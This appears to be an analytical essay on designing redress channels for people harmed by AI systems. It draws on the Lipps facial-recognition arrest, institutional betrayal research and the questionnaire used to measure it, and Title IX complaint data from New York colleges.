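# Designing redress channels for people harmed by AI systems

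## What a redress channel does and where complaints are lost

A redress channel is any route by which a person can report a harm and ask that someone stop, correct or pay for it. Examples include courts, ombudsmen (independent officials who settle complaints without a trial), regulators' complaints desks and the "report" buttons on websites. Most of these routes are older than modern artificial intelligence, and people now use them to seek redress for harms that AI systems cause, such as wrongful arrests, refused loans and fabricated intimate images.

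In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Most of the public detail comes from her legal complaint, which ABC News summarises in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). On her account, an investigator in a neighbouring police department ran facial recognition software on the suspect's fake ID, and the software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. She alleges that a Fargo detective then requested a warrant without investigating properly. She spent about six months in jail. For part of that time she was held in Tennessee over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the match may not account for all of it. She had lost her home and her car by the time she was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced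 bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

Lipps had several ways to seek redress, each offering a different remedy. Her defence in the criminal case ended her detention. To clear her name, her lawyers wanted the police to admit specific wrongdoing and state that she had no part in the thefts, but the police did neither, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). The police chief at the time admitted errors in March 2026 and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, citing the active investigation. She sued in September 2026, asking for $10 million. She could also have sent her story to a public database of AI incidents, which might have warned others but would not have paid her anything.

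### Four forms of redress

Harm here means damage to a person's body, mind, money or reputation, and redress is whatever stops, corrects or makes up for it. The complainant is the harmed person who uses the channel, even when a lawyer or parent files the complaint.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies AI supply chains, the networks of companies whose data, models and software go into one finished product. It sorts redress into the four forms in its title. Recourse halts the harm, as when Lipps left jail. Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the person to where she was before; Lipps has received only the dismissal of the charges. Reparation is compensation, and Lipps is asking for $10 million. Prevention stops the harm before it occurs, and Lipps says in her complaint that she hopes other officers will take more care.

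In the same scheme, each of these remedies requires consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the people whose cooperation the remedy needs agree to it or are effectively compelled to cooperate. Achievability means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. A statement clearing Lipps looks easy to achieve and lacks only consensus, which a lawsuit can sometimes force. Nobody can give her back six months of liberty, however willing they are, so claims like hers tend to turn into claims for money.

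Hopkins and colleagues add that all four first require somebody, not necessarily the party responsible, to recognise that a harm took place. Many complaints fail at this step.

### The stages of a complaint

A complaint goes through roughly the same eight stages in any channel. The harmed person notices the harm, finds a channel and makes a report. Staff then sort the report (triage), investigate it and reach a decision. Someone carries out the remedy. Finally, the organisation tells the complainant what it did and uses the case to prevent similar ones (feedback). Attrition is the loss of complaints between stages.

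In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) divide the same route into four steps: starting, choosing an avenue, collecting evidence, and responding to the decision. They also collect cases, mostly European and American, that show what stops people at each step.

It can be hard for people to notice that an AI system has harmed them. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from an academic paper. Some harms become visible only when many cases are compared. Hiring software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only their own rejection, which seemed ordinary. An authority can sometimes act when the harmed person cannot. In 2020, Finnish police used facial recognition software from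 the company Clearview AI to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. The police later reported a data breach, and the country's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be notified and their data erased.

Someone who does notice the harm must then work out where to go. Pi and Proctor describe a patchwork of company complaint desks, ombudsmen, regulators and courts, with little guidance on which suits which case. Companies have little reason to make their complaint desks easy to find unless a regulator, a fine or bad publicity pushes them. Courts are slow and expensive, and a claimant must show a concrete injury, trace it to the defendant and ask for a remedy a judge can order. These are hard to do when the harm is spread thinly over many people.

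Reports can also be lost because the person who receives them does not believe them. When a user of Tessa, a chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, described on Instagram a troubling exchange with it, the association's vice-president of communications accused the user of lying. She withdrew the accusation after other users objected. When a complaint is made privately, other users cannot see such a response and object to it.

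Opacity and "many hands" are two obstacles to investigation that Pi and Proctor discuss at length. Teachers in Houston had to go to court because they could not check the software that scored their performance and put their jobs at risk. Its developer treated the algorithm as a trade secret. The many-hands problem arises when so many firms contribute to a system that none of them answers for the result. The European Commission had proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of agreement.

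Hopkins and colleagues use an invented hospital case to illustrate the many-hands problem. A company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech. The update improves the software overall but makes it mistranscribe a few medical terms in certain accents. The errors pass through the patient's record into a second company's model, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors respond too slowly to some patients in danger. The speech company may not know that its update affected the sepsis model. The hospital can buy a different sepsis model, but the new one may use the same faulty notes. If a single firm owned every piece, it could trace the fault more easily but would have little incentive to admit it. A patient could reasonably complain to the hospital and still never learn what went wrong.

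Even a favourable decision can leave much of the harm unrepaired. UK exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments, but this did not restore the places students had lost in the meantime. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefits fraud, but Pi and Proctor object that money alone leaves the biased system unchanged. They found that organisations rarely offer psychological support, although the redress process itself wears people down. They quote the scholar Sara Ahmed on formal complaints: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled."

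### Yield

Yield is the share of harmed people who end up with a remedy. It is the product of the pass rates at every stage:

yield = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the proportion of people at one stage who reach the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system harms 1,000 people. Of these, 30% report it, the channel accepts half of the reports, it upholds 40% of those it accepts, and half of the people who win receive the remedy. The yield is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

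| Stage | Pass rate | People left of 1,000 | Final remedies if this stage alone lost nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 30% | 300 | 100 |
| Acceptance at triage | 50% | 150 | 60 |
| Complaint upheld | 40% | 60 | 75 |
| Remedy delivered | 50% | 30 | 60 |

No single figure in the second column looks scandalous, but multiplied together they leave few people with a remedy. The last column shows where there is most to gain, which is always the stage with the lowest pass rate, in this case reporting. The organisation is also worst placed to see losses at this stage, because its files begin with the 300 reports and contain no record of the other 700 people. Those files show 30 remedies, a success rate of 10%. The 30% reporting rate also combines several earlier losses. For example, three quarters of the people may have noticed the harm, four fifths of those found the channel, and half of those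 went ahead with a report.

The formula counts only people who really suffered the harm, but a real inbox also holds mistaken and dishonest claims, so a low rate of upheld complaints does not by itself prove that a channel is bad. The pass rates also affect one another. If a publicity campaign doubled the reports to 600 and the staff could still take on only 150, acceptance would fall to 25% and the yield would stay at 3%. The yield also depends on what counts as a remedy. Lipps's case is a success if the measure is release from jail, but so far a failure if it is compensation. Feedback is not a factor in the formula because it changes how many people the system harms next time and how many of them report it.

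### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's belief in a channel, and trustworthiness is whether the channel deserves that belief. People can trust a bad channel or distrust a good one, and yield alone can't show which is happening. Suppose a second channel for the same 1,000 people handles every report perfectly but has such a poor reputation that only 3% of them use it. It delivers 30 remedies, the same number as the first. The first channel needs better triage, decisions and delivery before anyone advertises it, while the second needs people to find out how good it is.

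Trusting an untrustworthy channel is more dangerous than distrusting a trustworthy one, because it draws people into giving evidence, time and sometimes their names to an organisation that will do little with them. A bad response can also injure them further, which psychologists call institutional betrayal when it comes from an institution the person depends on. A designer who focuses only on trust will be tempted to rely on reassuring language, but even a sound channel may go unused if people don't trust it. The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE*, a policy agenda on AI, argues that the public will not trust abstract statements of fairness or responsibility, and that trust will return only when institutions turn those commitments into procedures. That seems right but incomplete, since people also need to know that the procedures exist.

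### Channels for AI harms

Four kinds of channel matter most for AI. Incident reporting gives a company, a database or an authority a record that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Takedown removes material, such as a fabricated intimate image, from a service at the request of the person it harms. Appeal lets people request a new review of a decision that an automated system made or shaped. Whistleblowing lets people inside an AI company report dangers or wrongdoing that outsiders cannot see, often on behalf of strangers.

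Government support for such routes varies widely. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Of these, 58 (43%) had an official framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) covering access to redress and remedy, but only 33 (24%) had any government initiative on the subject. The average score for redress was 28 out of 100. The index's other policy topics average 42% for frameworks and 33% for initiatives, so redress is about as common in official documents, but governments act on it less often.

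Frameworks on redress exist in 78% of the European countries in the sample, 33% of the African ones and 21% of those in South and Central America. The researchers found no government initiatives on redress in South and Central America or the Caribbean. Much of Europe's lead comes from European Union law, which they counted for each of the 21 member states sampled. These figures show what governments have written and started, not how many people obtained a remedy, so they cannot be used to calculate any country's yield. Adams and colleagues observe that many harms stay hidden because reporting mechanisms are inaccessible and AI systems are opaque, so the number of harmed people is also unknown.

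### Why look at campus complaints

We have to look outside AI for a redress channel with a longer history. One example is the system US colleges use to handle sexual misconduct complaints under Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. It has produced public records, and researchers have studied both the students who use it and those who stay away. A college that receives a complaint also has its own reputation at stake, as an AI company does when a user reports its product.

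The comparison is weakest at the start of the process. A student who has been assaulted may hesitate over what to call it, but she does not usually have to discover that a hidden system was involved, and she belongs to the college that will hear her complaint. A person harmed by AI may not know that an AI system was involved, and she may have no relationship with its maker. A social media photograph was enough to expose Lipps to software used by a police department in a state she had never visited. People in her position cannot use a complaint form that requires a customer login.

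## Institutional betrayal and how it is measured

The idea of institutional betrayal grew out of research on abuse within families. In the 1990s the psychologist Jennifer Freyd proposed betrayal trauma theory, which holds that abuse by someone the victim trusts or depends on does more harm than abuse by a stranger. Freyd argued that a child abused by a parent copes by failing to notice the abuse, or even by forgetting it, because full awareness would endanger a relationship she cannot do without. This "betrayal blindness" preserves the relationship but leaves her exposed to more abuse, and the distress comes out in other ways, such as anxiety, physical illness and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). Memory researchers dispute the claim about forgetting, but the argument about institutions does not depend on it.

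People depend on institutions too. A student may get her housing, education, health care and wages from a single university. Smith and Freyd, in *Institutional Betrayal* (2014), argue that when an institution harms someone who depends on it, or fails her after someone else has harmed her, it causes further injury. They cite a study in which women veterans who were sexually assaulted during military service reported more health problems than those assaulted only in civilian life, even after the researchers accounted for the number of assaults. The result fits the theory, since service members depend on the military for safety and employment, but military and civilian assaults may also differ in other ways.

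### What counts as betrayal

In *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, Freyd defines institutional betrayal as "wrongdoings perpetrated by an institution upon individuals dependent on that institution". This includes failing to prevent or respond supportively to wrongdoing by individuals when people could reasonably expect protection.

Institutional betrayal can be an act or an omission. Smith and Freyd illustrate both with the case of Lizzy Seeberg, a student at Saint Mary's College, who told police at the neighbouring University of Notre Dame that a football player had sexually assaulted her. She died by suicide ten days after her report. The police did not interview the player until two weeks after the report (an omission), and the university later refused to give her parents the records of her complaint (an act). A disciplinary hearing found the player "not responsible".

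Omissions are harder to recognise, because the complainant may not know what the institution should have done. Betrayal that is part of a pattern can also look like an isolated mistake, because each complainant sees only her own case, as iTutorGroup's rejected applicants did.

Smith and Freyd list four characteristics of the institutions that most often face serious allegations of abuse:

- **Strict membership.** Members must meet clear standards and conform, as in armies, churches and sports teams.
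- **Prestige.** The standing of the institution or its leaders makes abuse harder to see, and a steep hierarchy leaves few people to whom anyone can report a leader.
- **Priorities.** Leaders put reputation or performance above members' welfare. At Penn State University, officials buried allegations of child abuse over 14 years to protect the university's name.
- **Denial.** When an allegation comes, leaders cast doubt on the accuser or describe the perpetrator as one "bad apple".

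Smith and Freyd caution that the list is incomplete and that an institution without these features can still betray people. They also drew the list from known scandals, without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much any of these features raises the risk. Many prestigious, hierarchical institutions may handle complaints well.

### The questionnaire

Smith and Freyd created the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ) to count such acts and omissions. A respondent first answers questions about a harmful experience, usually sexual assault. She then thinks of an institution she belongs or belonged to and ticks each way it played a role. The original version has seven items, and the score is the number ticked. The table shows how often the women in the first published study ticked each item.

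| What the institution did or failed to do | Women who ticked it, of 233 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made such experiences seem common or no big deal | 50 | 21.5% |
| Created an environment that made them seem more likely | 39 | 16.7% |
| Took no proactive steps to prevent them | 25 | 10.7% |
| Made it difficult to report | 21 | 9.0% |
| Covered up the experience | 20 | 8.6% |
| Responded inadequately to a report | 9 | 3.9% |
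| Punished the woman in some way | 5 | 2.1% |

The items cover what happened, not how betrayed the respondent felt. This makes the IBQ a checklist, like a list of illnesses on a medical form. We wouldn't expect the items on such a list to correlate, so this usual test of a psychological scale matters less here. But every item counts equally, so a woman whose university punished her for the experience gets the same one point as a woman who thought its prevention work was weak.

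The low figure for inadequate responses is calculated from all 233 women, including those who never made a report and so could not have received a bad response. It therefore does not show how the institutions treated the women who did report.

The second version, in Smith and Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ)*, has 12 items. The five new ones cover mishandling a disciplinary case, denying the person's experience, suggesting the experience might affect the institution's reputation, making the person feel she is no longer a valued member, and making it difficult for her to remain a member.

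### The 2013 study

*Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013) introduced the IBQ and gave the idea of institutional betrayal its first direct empirical support. Smith and Freyd surveyed students at a large public university in the north-western United States. The students signed up for course credit without knowing the topic, which reduces the risk that strong feelings about it affected who volunteered. The analysis covers the 345 women, of whom 233 (68%) reported at least one unwanted sexual experience, with or without coercion. Smith and Freyd compared these women's IBQ answers with their scores on a 40-item checklist of trauma symptoms.

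Institutional betrayal was about equally common among women who reported coercion (47% ticked at least one item) and those who did not (45%). Smith and Freyd take this as a sign that the IBQ measures something other than how bad the assault was. Universities or parts of them, such as residence halls, made up 56% of the institutions the women named, followed by fraternities and sororities at 19%.

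The abstract states that women who reported betrayal had higher levels of four kinds of symptoms, and gives an R² for each: 0.10 for anxiety, 0.17 for trauma-specific sexual symptoms, 0.11 for dissociation and 0.12 for problems with sexual functioning. R² is the share of the differences between people that a statistical model accounts for. A reader could easily conclude that betrayal accounts for 10% to 17% of the differences in symptoms. It accounts for much less, because each model had three ingredients:

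symptoms = a + b₁E + b₂B + b₃(E × B)

Here E is the number of types of unwanted sexual experience a woman reported, B is her IBQ score, and E × B is their interaction. A positive b₃ means symptoms rise more steeply with unwanted experiences among women who report more betrayal. The published R² covers all three terms together. Squaring the correlation between E and each symptom gives the share of variance that unwanted experiences explain alone, and subtracting that share from R² gives what the two betrayal terms add.

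| Symptoms | Full model | Unwanted experiences alone | Added by betrayal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma-specific sexual symptoms | 17% | 14% | 3 points |
| Sexual functioning | 12% | 11% | 1 point |
| Dissociation | 11% | 10% | 1 point |
| Anxiety | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The betrayal terms add practically nothing for depression and sleep problems. Betrayal was not a significant predictor on its own in any of the six models, so the only evidence for its effect is the interaction. The paper's text describes the interaction as significant for all four outcomes above, but the results table marks it as significant only for anxiety and trauma-specific sexual symptoms. The anxiety result is borderline, and with six models, one borderline result could easily be due to chance.

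A small share of the differences can still hide a large effect on a few people. Most women in the sample scored 0 or 1 on the IBQ, and only five said that an institution had punished them. The survey is too small to show how punishment affected those five. It provides weak support for the claim that betrayal makes trauma worse, and the title, which includes the words "institutional betrayal exacerbates sexual trauma", overstates this evidence.

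### One thing or several?

A total score makes most sense if the items measure one thing. Smith and Freyd found no sign in the 2013 data that the items measured several things, but the single component they extracted accounted for only 28% of the variation in answers.

Reffi, Pinciotti and Orcutt (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire, Version 2*, tested the 12-item version on 426 survivors of sexual assault recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The answers fit two factors, not one: what the institution did that promoted the assault, and how it responded afterwards. Scores were higher among people who had told a formal support provider and people who had suffered more severe assaults. But scores were unrelated to stress, depression, anxiety or symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a serious failure to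 replicate the link that made the questionnaire interesting.

Other researchers have split the items differently. *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* (Dufour, 2026) describes a study of 235 survivors of military sexual trauma that suggested three factors: the environment, the response, and whether the person still felt she belonged. Dufour also notes that almost every study using the IBQ has altered it. For example, *Isn't high school bad enough already?* (Lind, Adams-Clark and Freyd, 2020) used a four-point scale instead of yes and no, so totals ran from 0 to 36. A score of 4 therefore means different things in different papers, and their rates of betrayal may not be comparable.

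The division between climate and response matters when designing a redress channel. In *Factors of Institutional Betrayal Associated with PTSD Symptoms*, Adams-Clark, Harsey and Freyd (2024) scored the two parts separately for 178 students whom another student had sexually assaulted. Of these students, 39% ticked at least one item about the climate before the assault, and 19% ticked at least one about the response. Each score had a correlation of 0.32 with PTSD symptoms. In a model that included both scores and controlled for past assaults, only climate predicted symptoms.

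Only seven of the 178 students had reported to the Title IX office, and the researchers had dropped the three items that apply only after an official report. The "response" score therefore measures experiences such as denial, cover-up and feeling unwelcome among students, most of whom had made no official report. The finding suggests that many people form a view of an institution well before they need to file a complaint, but it doesn't show that a bad investigation is harmless.

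### Does betrayal cause the extra distress?

In most later studies, people who report more betrayal are worse off. Christl, Pham and colleagues (2024) reviewed 37 empirical studies in *When Institutions Harm Those Who Depend on Them*. They described a strong foundation of research but called for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, because without them it is hard to tell what causes what.

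Adams-Clark and Freyd (2026), in *Contextual Factors Associated with Posttraumatic Stress Among Campus Sexual Assault Survivors*, surveyed 245 students who had told a friend or relative about an assault at college. Institutional betrayal alone had a correlation of 0.35 with post-traumatic stress, which accounts for about 12% of the differences in students' symptoms. Adams-Clark and Freyd then added factors to a model in three steps. Past assaults, demographic traits, self-blame and avoidance (such as coping by distraction or drink) accounted for 39.6% of the differences. The student's relationship with the attacker, social support and other people's reactions added 8.7 percentage points, and betrayal, entered last, added 2.4. Each extra item ticked on the IBQ was associated with about 1.7 more points on an 80-point symptom scale.

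The last figure could be too low. If a university's bad response leads a student to blame herself or avoid reminders, then controlling for self-blame and avoidance removes part of the effect of betrayal. The figure could also be too high, because students may already be distressed when they answer the questionnaire. Adams-Clark and Freyd accept that severe symptoms might make people more likely to be treated badly.

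Distress can also affect memory. All these studies ask people to look back, and a student who is suffering may search harder for what her university did wrong. This is a bigger problem for items that call for judgement, such as whether an institution made assault "seem" common, than for fairly concrete ones, such as whether it punished someone. The climate items are the most open to interpretation, and they are also the ones that respondents tick most often and that predicted PTSD symptoms in 2024.

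The samples are narrow too. Dufour's review *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal* (2024) covers 100 works on how institutions respond to campus sexual violence, and 89% of them come from the United States. The 2013, 2024 and 2026 surveys all drew on students at a large public university in the same region. Freyd, who proposed the concept, co-wrote all three.

Other studies have found a link between institutional betrayal and distress. Adams-Clark and Freyd (2021), in *COVID-19-related institutional betrayal associated with trauma symptoms among undergraduate students*, found it in students' accounts of how their university handled the pandemic. In health care, Dufour describes a 42-item version of the measure, covering bad experiences with providers and hospitals, with two factors similar to those Reffi and colleagues found. Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023), in *Institutional courage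 buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*, studied 317 people who had experienced sexual harassment at work. Those who reported more betrayal also tended to report more depression (r = 0.30), more anxiety (r = 0.23) and lower job satisfaction (r = −0.36). This study also recruited through Mechanical Turk, so that recruitment method alone cannot explain why Reffi and colleagues found no link with distress.

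Bad institutional responses probably add to people's distress, since it would be strange if being disbelieved or punished had no effect. How much they add is unknown, but surveys so far suggest that the increase is modest for the average person.

### Institutional courage

Freyd's proposed remedy is "institutional courage", a commitment to seek the truth and act morally in spite of risk and short-term cost. Freyd (2018), in *When Sexual Assault Victims Speak Out, Their Institutions Often Betray Them*, sets out ten steps. An institution should:

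1. obey criminal and civil rights law, and go beyond the minimum;
2. respond sensitively when victims disclose;
3. listen to them, accept responsibility and apologise;
4. reward whistleblowers;
5. study its own conduct regularly;
6. run anonymous surveys and publish a summary;
7. educate its leaders about the research;
8. be open about data and policies;
9. use its particular strengths against the wider problem;
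10. pay for all of this.

Oregon State University did several of these things in Brenda Tracy's case. It publicly apologised for how it had handled her report of rape more than a decade earlier, then hired her to advise on sexual assault.

The main test of whether courage helps is the workplace study by Smidt and colleagues. They wrote an 18-item questionnaire about supportive acts and gave it to the harassed employees together with the IBQ. About 55% reported at least one betrayal and 76% at least one act of courage, so many had experienced both from the same employer. The two scores had almost no correlation (−0.08). This is surprising if courage is an antidote to betrayal, especially as "covering up the experience" is on one list and "not covering up the experience" is on the other. The scoring may be part of the reason, because an employee who never told her employer can answer "not applicable"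 to many items on both lists, which lowers both totals.

Among employees who reported a lot of betrayal, those who also reported a lot of courage from their employer were more satisfied with their jobs and more committed to the employer. This buffering effect was small, adding about 2 percentage points to the variation each model explained. Courage did not weaken the link between betrayal and depression or anxiety. At very high levels of betrayal, it was associated with more physical symptoms. Smidt and colleagues suggest this may be because employees saw the gestures as insincere, or because of a few unusual respondents. However, Adams-Clark and Freyd cite a study of student survivors in which courage weakened the link between betrayal and trauma symptoms.

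Institutional betrayal did not correlate with trust in management, and institutional courage correlated with it only slightly (0.14). These are the most awkward results for a designer who wants people to trust a channel. However, the scale may have measured trust poorly in this sample, since it barely correlated with job satisfaction either (0.12).

Smidt and colleagues totalled employees' reports about their employers, collected at one point in time. They did not test any of the ten steps separately, and no employer changed its practice for the study. Some steps, such as apologising and publishing data, are sensible for other reasons, but a company can't use this evidence to decide which step to fund first. Smith and Freyd had already described a better test in 2014, which is to measure harm and betrayal in an institution, change its policies, and then measure again several times. Comparing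 the results with those from similar institutions that change nothing would make the test stronger.

### When does the concept apply to AI?

The definition requires dependence, and people harmed by AI systems vary widely in how far they depend on the organisation responsible.

A benefits claimant clearly depends on the agency handling her claim, because she needs the money and cannot apply to a rival. Smith and Freyd argue that needing an institution can create "an unavoidable dependency" even in someone who distrusts it. Rosenthal, Christl and colleagues, in *Applying an Institutional Betrayal Lens to Caregiver Perceptions of Child Maltreatment Investigations*, apply the concept of institutional betrayal to a similar group, caregivers who have to rely on a child protection system that is investigating their family. The Dutch families whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud were in much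 the same position.

Someone who uses a companion chatbot can close her account, so her dependence is less obvious. But if she relies on the chatbot for comfort, her situation resembles the close relationships that betrayal trauma theory originally addressed. She is attached to the chatbot, and she depends on the company because it can change or withdraw the product. A person who tried the chatbot twice out of curiosity does not depend on the company in this way. An official of the National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of the Tessa chatbot of lying, and that user is a clearer case of dependence if she had turned to the association for help. Freyd uses the term institutional DARVO ("deny, attack, reverse victim and offender") for an institution's denying a complaint, attacking the person who made it and presenting itself as the victim.

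A person whose face appears in a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image or video) may never have used the tool that made it or the website that shows it. In that case, she had no relationship with either company before the harm, so "betrayal" is the wrong word for their failure to prevent it, however blameworthy that failure is. Once the image is online, she depends on the website because only the website can delete its copy. Smith and Freyd describe omissions as typically involving actions "promised by or available solely through the institution", and removal is such an action. If the website ignores her removal request, that response is arguably a betrayal. Angela Lipps had no dealings with the maker of the facial recognition software either, but in jail she depended entirely on the police and courts to correct the mistake.

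So the test has to be applied separately to the time before the harm and the time after it. The questions for each period are whether the person could get what she needed elsewhere and whether she had good reason to expect protection. If the answers differ between the two periods, the two-factor version of the IBQ is more useful than a single total, because the response items can apply to someone even when the climate items make no sense for her. The items about being a valued member would need rewriting for anyone who was never a member.

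Even where the concept fits, its central prediction needs more testing. If dependence makes betrayal so harmful, the same bad response should hurt a dependent person more than an independent one. Smith and Freyd's 2013 study found no difference in how much betrayal was reported by women who still belonged to the institution and women who had left, but it did not test this prediction about harm. AI companies often take complaints from heavily dependent users and complete strangers through the same form, so their complainants would be a good group for testing it.

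## What happens to Title IX complaints after they are filed

When a student reports sexual misconduct to her college under Title IX, the report rarely leads to another student's expulsion. In New York, where state law makes colleges count reports at each stage, about 2% of reported incidents led to an expulsion and 4% to a suspension. Far more led to a referral to counselling or other services, which may be all that some complainants wanted.

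### From report to appeal

Every college that takes federal money must appoint a Title IX coordinator, who receives reports and oversees the response. Reports can come from the complainant, a friend or a member of staff. Many colleges require most employees, known as mandated reporters, to pass on anything they hear about sexual misconduct, whether or not the student agrees.

The coordinator contacts the complainant and offers supportive measures, which are free and do not punish anyone. Examples are counselling, extra time for coursework, a different room or class schedule, and a no-contact order, which requires two students to keep away from each other. The complainant can accept these measures without taking the complaint further.

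A formal complaint is a signed document that accuses someone (the respondent) and asks the college to investigate. Either the complainant or the college's Title IX coordinator can sign it. The coordinator might do so if, for example, the respondent seems dangerous to others. The college must dismiss the complaint under Title IX if the alleged conduct falls outside the legal definition of sexual harassment, or if it took place abroad or outside the college's activities, but it can still pursue the case under its own code of conduct. It may also dismiss a complaint if the complainant withdraws it or the respondent leaves.

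An investigator then gathers evidence, and both students have at least ten days to read it and reply. At a live hearing, each student's adviser, who may be a lawyer, can cross-examine the other student and the witnesses. A decision-maker who did not run the investigation finds the respondent "responsible" or "not responsible". If the finding is "responsible", the college chooses a sanction, from compulsory training to expulsion. Either student can appeal on grounds of procedural error, new evidence or bias. The two can also agree to an informal resolution, such as mediation, at any time before the finding.

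### How the federal rules have changed

These steps follow a federal rule from 2020 that successive governments have disagreed about. In 2011 the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the US Department of Education that enforces Title IX, sent colleges a "Dear Colleague" letter explaining how it read the law. OCR confirmed that a college's duties over sexual harassment also cover sexual violence. It also told colleges to decide cases on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a college finds against the respondent if the accusation is more likely true than not. The department withdrew the letter in 2017 and issued interim guidance that let colleges choose a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

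The 2020 rule kept that choice and required colleges to hold live hearings with cross-examination. *Examining Incidents of Sexual Misconduct Reported to Title IX Coordinators* (Richards, Claxton and Gillespie, 2021) recounts that some people welcomed the rule as fairer to accused students, while others predicted that fewer victims would come forward.

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule that let colleges drop live hearings and widened the definition of harassment. It also extended Title IX to discrimination based on gender identity, which was one of the main reasons courts objected to the rule. Judges had already blocked it in 26 states when a federal court in Kentucky struck down the whole rule in January 2025. The Education Department then told colleges to move open investigations to the 2020 rule immediately, according to NAICU's *Department of Education Reverts to Trump's Title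 IX Rule* (2025). The procedure could therefore change partway through a complainant's case.

The department formally repealed the 2024 rule in September 2026, and the 2020 rule is now in force. The repeal changed little in practice, since the department says it had not enforced the 2024 rule for over a year and a half (Modan, 2026, *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books*).

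Critics of the 2020 rule think it makes complaints too hard to win. *False Protection* (Sweeney, 2026), an article hostile to the Trump administration, quotes Tracey Vitchers, who runs the campaign group It's On Us. Vitchers argues that changing one word created a barrier, because harassment once had to be severe, pervasive or objectively offensive, and now it has to be all three. The change matters for a student who receives a single vile message, but much less for one who has been raped, because the rule counts sexual assault, dating violence, domestic violence and stalking as harassment without applying this test. Vitchers also compares the "clear and convincing" standard to a criminal trial. That standard is stricter than a preponderance of the evidence, but less strict than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal trial requires.

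A lawsuit against Cornell University has revived the argument. *What we know about the lawsuit and investigation* (Gainor, 2026) reports that a former student alleges a drugging and gang rape at a fraternity house in 2024, and that prosecutors have reopened their investigation. Vitchers links Cornell's handling of the case to the 2020 rule. But Richards and colleagues warn that lawsuits are not representative of all reports, most of which never reach a court or a newspaper.

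### New York's records

New York's 2015 "Enough is Enough" law has required colleges since 2018 to send the state yearly totals of the sexual assault, domestic violence, dating violence and stalking incidents reported to their coordinators. Richards and colleagues analysed the 2018 figures from 209 colleges with nearly 1.2 million students in total. Ten other colleges sent no data. The percentages in the third column below are shares of all 3,829 incidents.

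| Stage | Number | Share of all incidents | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported to the coordinator | 3,829 | 100% | – |
| Complainant or college sought the conduct process | 870 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| College processed the case | 769 | 20.1% | 88.4% |
| Case reached a finding | 691 | 18.0% | 89.9% |
| Finding of "responsible" | 412 | 10.8% | 59.6% |
| Suspension | 160 | 4.2% | 38.8% of the 412 |
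| Expulsion | 77 | 2.0% | 18.7% of the 412 |

Far more cases drop out at the start than at any later stage. In 2,959 incidents (77%), neither the complainant nor the college sought the conduct process, the college's formal disciplinary procedure. When either did, the case usually went ahead.

The later rows are inconsistent. Colleges listed another 237 cases as withdrawn or informally resolved. Adding these to the 691 findings gives 928 outcomes, which is more than the 769 cases processed and even the 870 in which anyone sought the process. Either the categories overlap or the data contain errors. At community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses, the findings alone (112) outnumber the processed cases (109).

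One likely reason is that the unit changes from row to row. New York Education Law's *Reporting Aggregate Data to the Department* (2019) has colleges count incidents, then the individuals who sought the conduct process, and then cases. Mohawk Valley Community College's summary, *Reporting aggregate data to NYSED*, next calls for the number of respondents found responsible. A single case against three students could therefore produce three findings. A case that began in one year and ended in the next could also distort the totals. An organisation can avoid these problems by giving each complaint a number and logging every later step under that number.

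The published analysis also misreports the share of community college findings that were "responsible" as 54.69%, when 77 of 112 is 69%. These errors don't change the overall pattern, because no plausible correction would make 870 a majority of 3,829. Small differences between the later stages are less reliable.

Outcomes also varied by type of college. Independent (private) colleges recorded 39% of their processed cases as withdrawn or informally resolved, compared with 18% at public four-year colleges. Independent colleges found the respondent responsible in 52.5% of findings, compared with 66.7% at public four-year colleges. Richards and colleagues advise against ranking colleges on such figures, since the strength of the evidence and the people running each office also differ. One independent college recorded 282 incidents and several colleges recorded none, which may mean that those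 colleges are safe or that their students don't trust them enough to report.

### Records from other colleges

Richards had found much the same in a 2019 study of 1,054 incidents reported in 2015 at 42 colleges in a Mid-Atlantic state. Nearly 76% did not go through the formal process. Fewer than half of those that did ended in a finding of "responsible", a lower share than in New York. Of the cases with that finding, 18% led to expulsion and 29% to suspension. So at most about 2% of all reported incidents ended in expulsion. As in New York, more than 70% of the people who reported incidents were referred by the college to counselling or similar services.

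A 2014 *Huffington Post* investigation of records from 32 colleges found similar sanctions. The colleges expelled 17% of students found responsible and suspended 26%.

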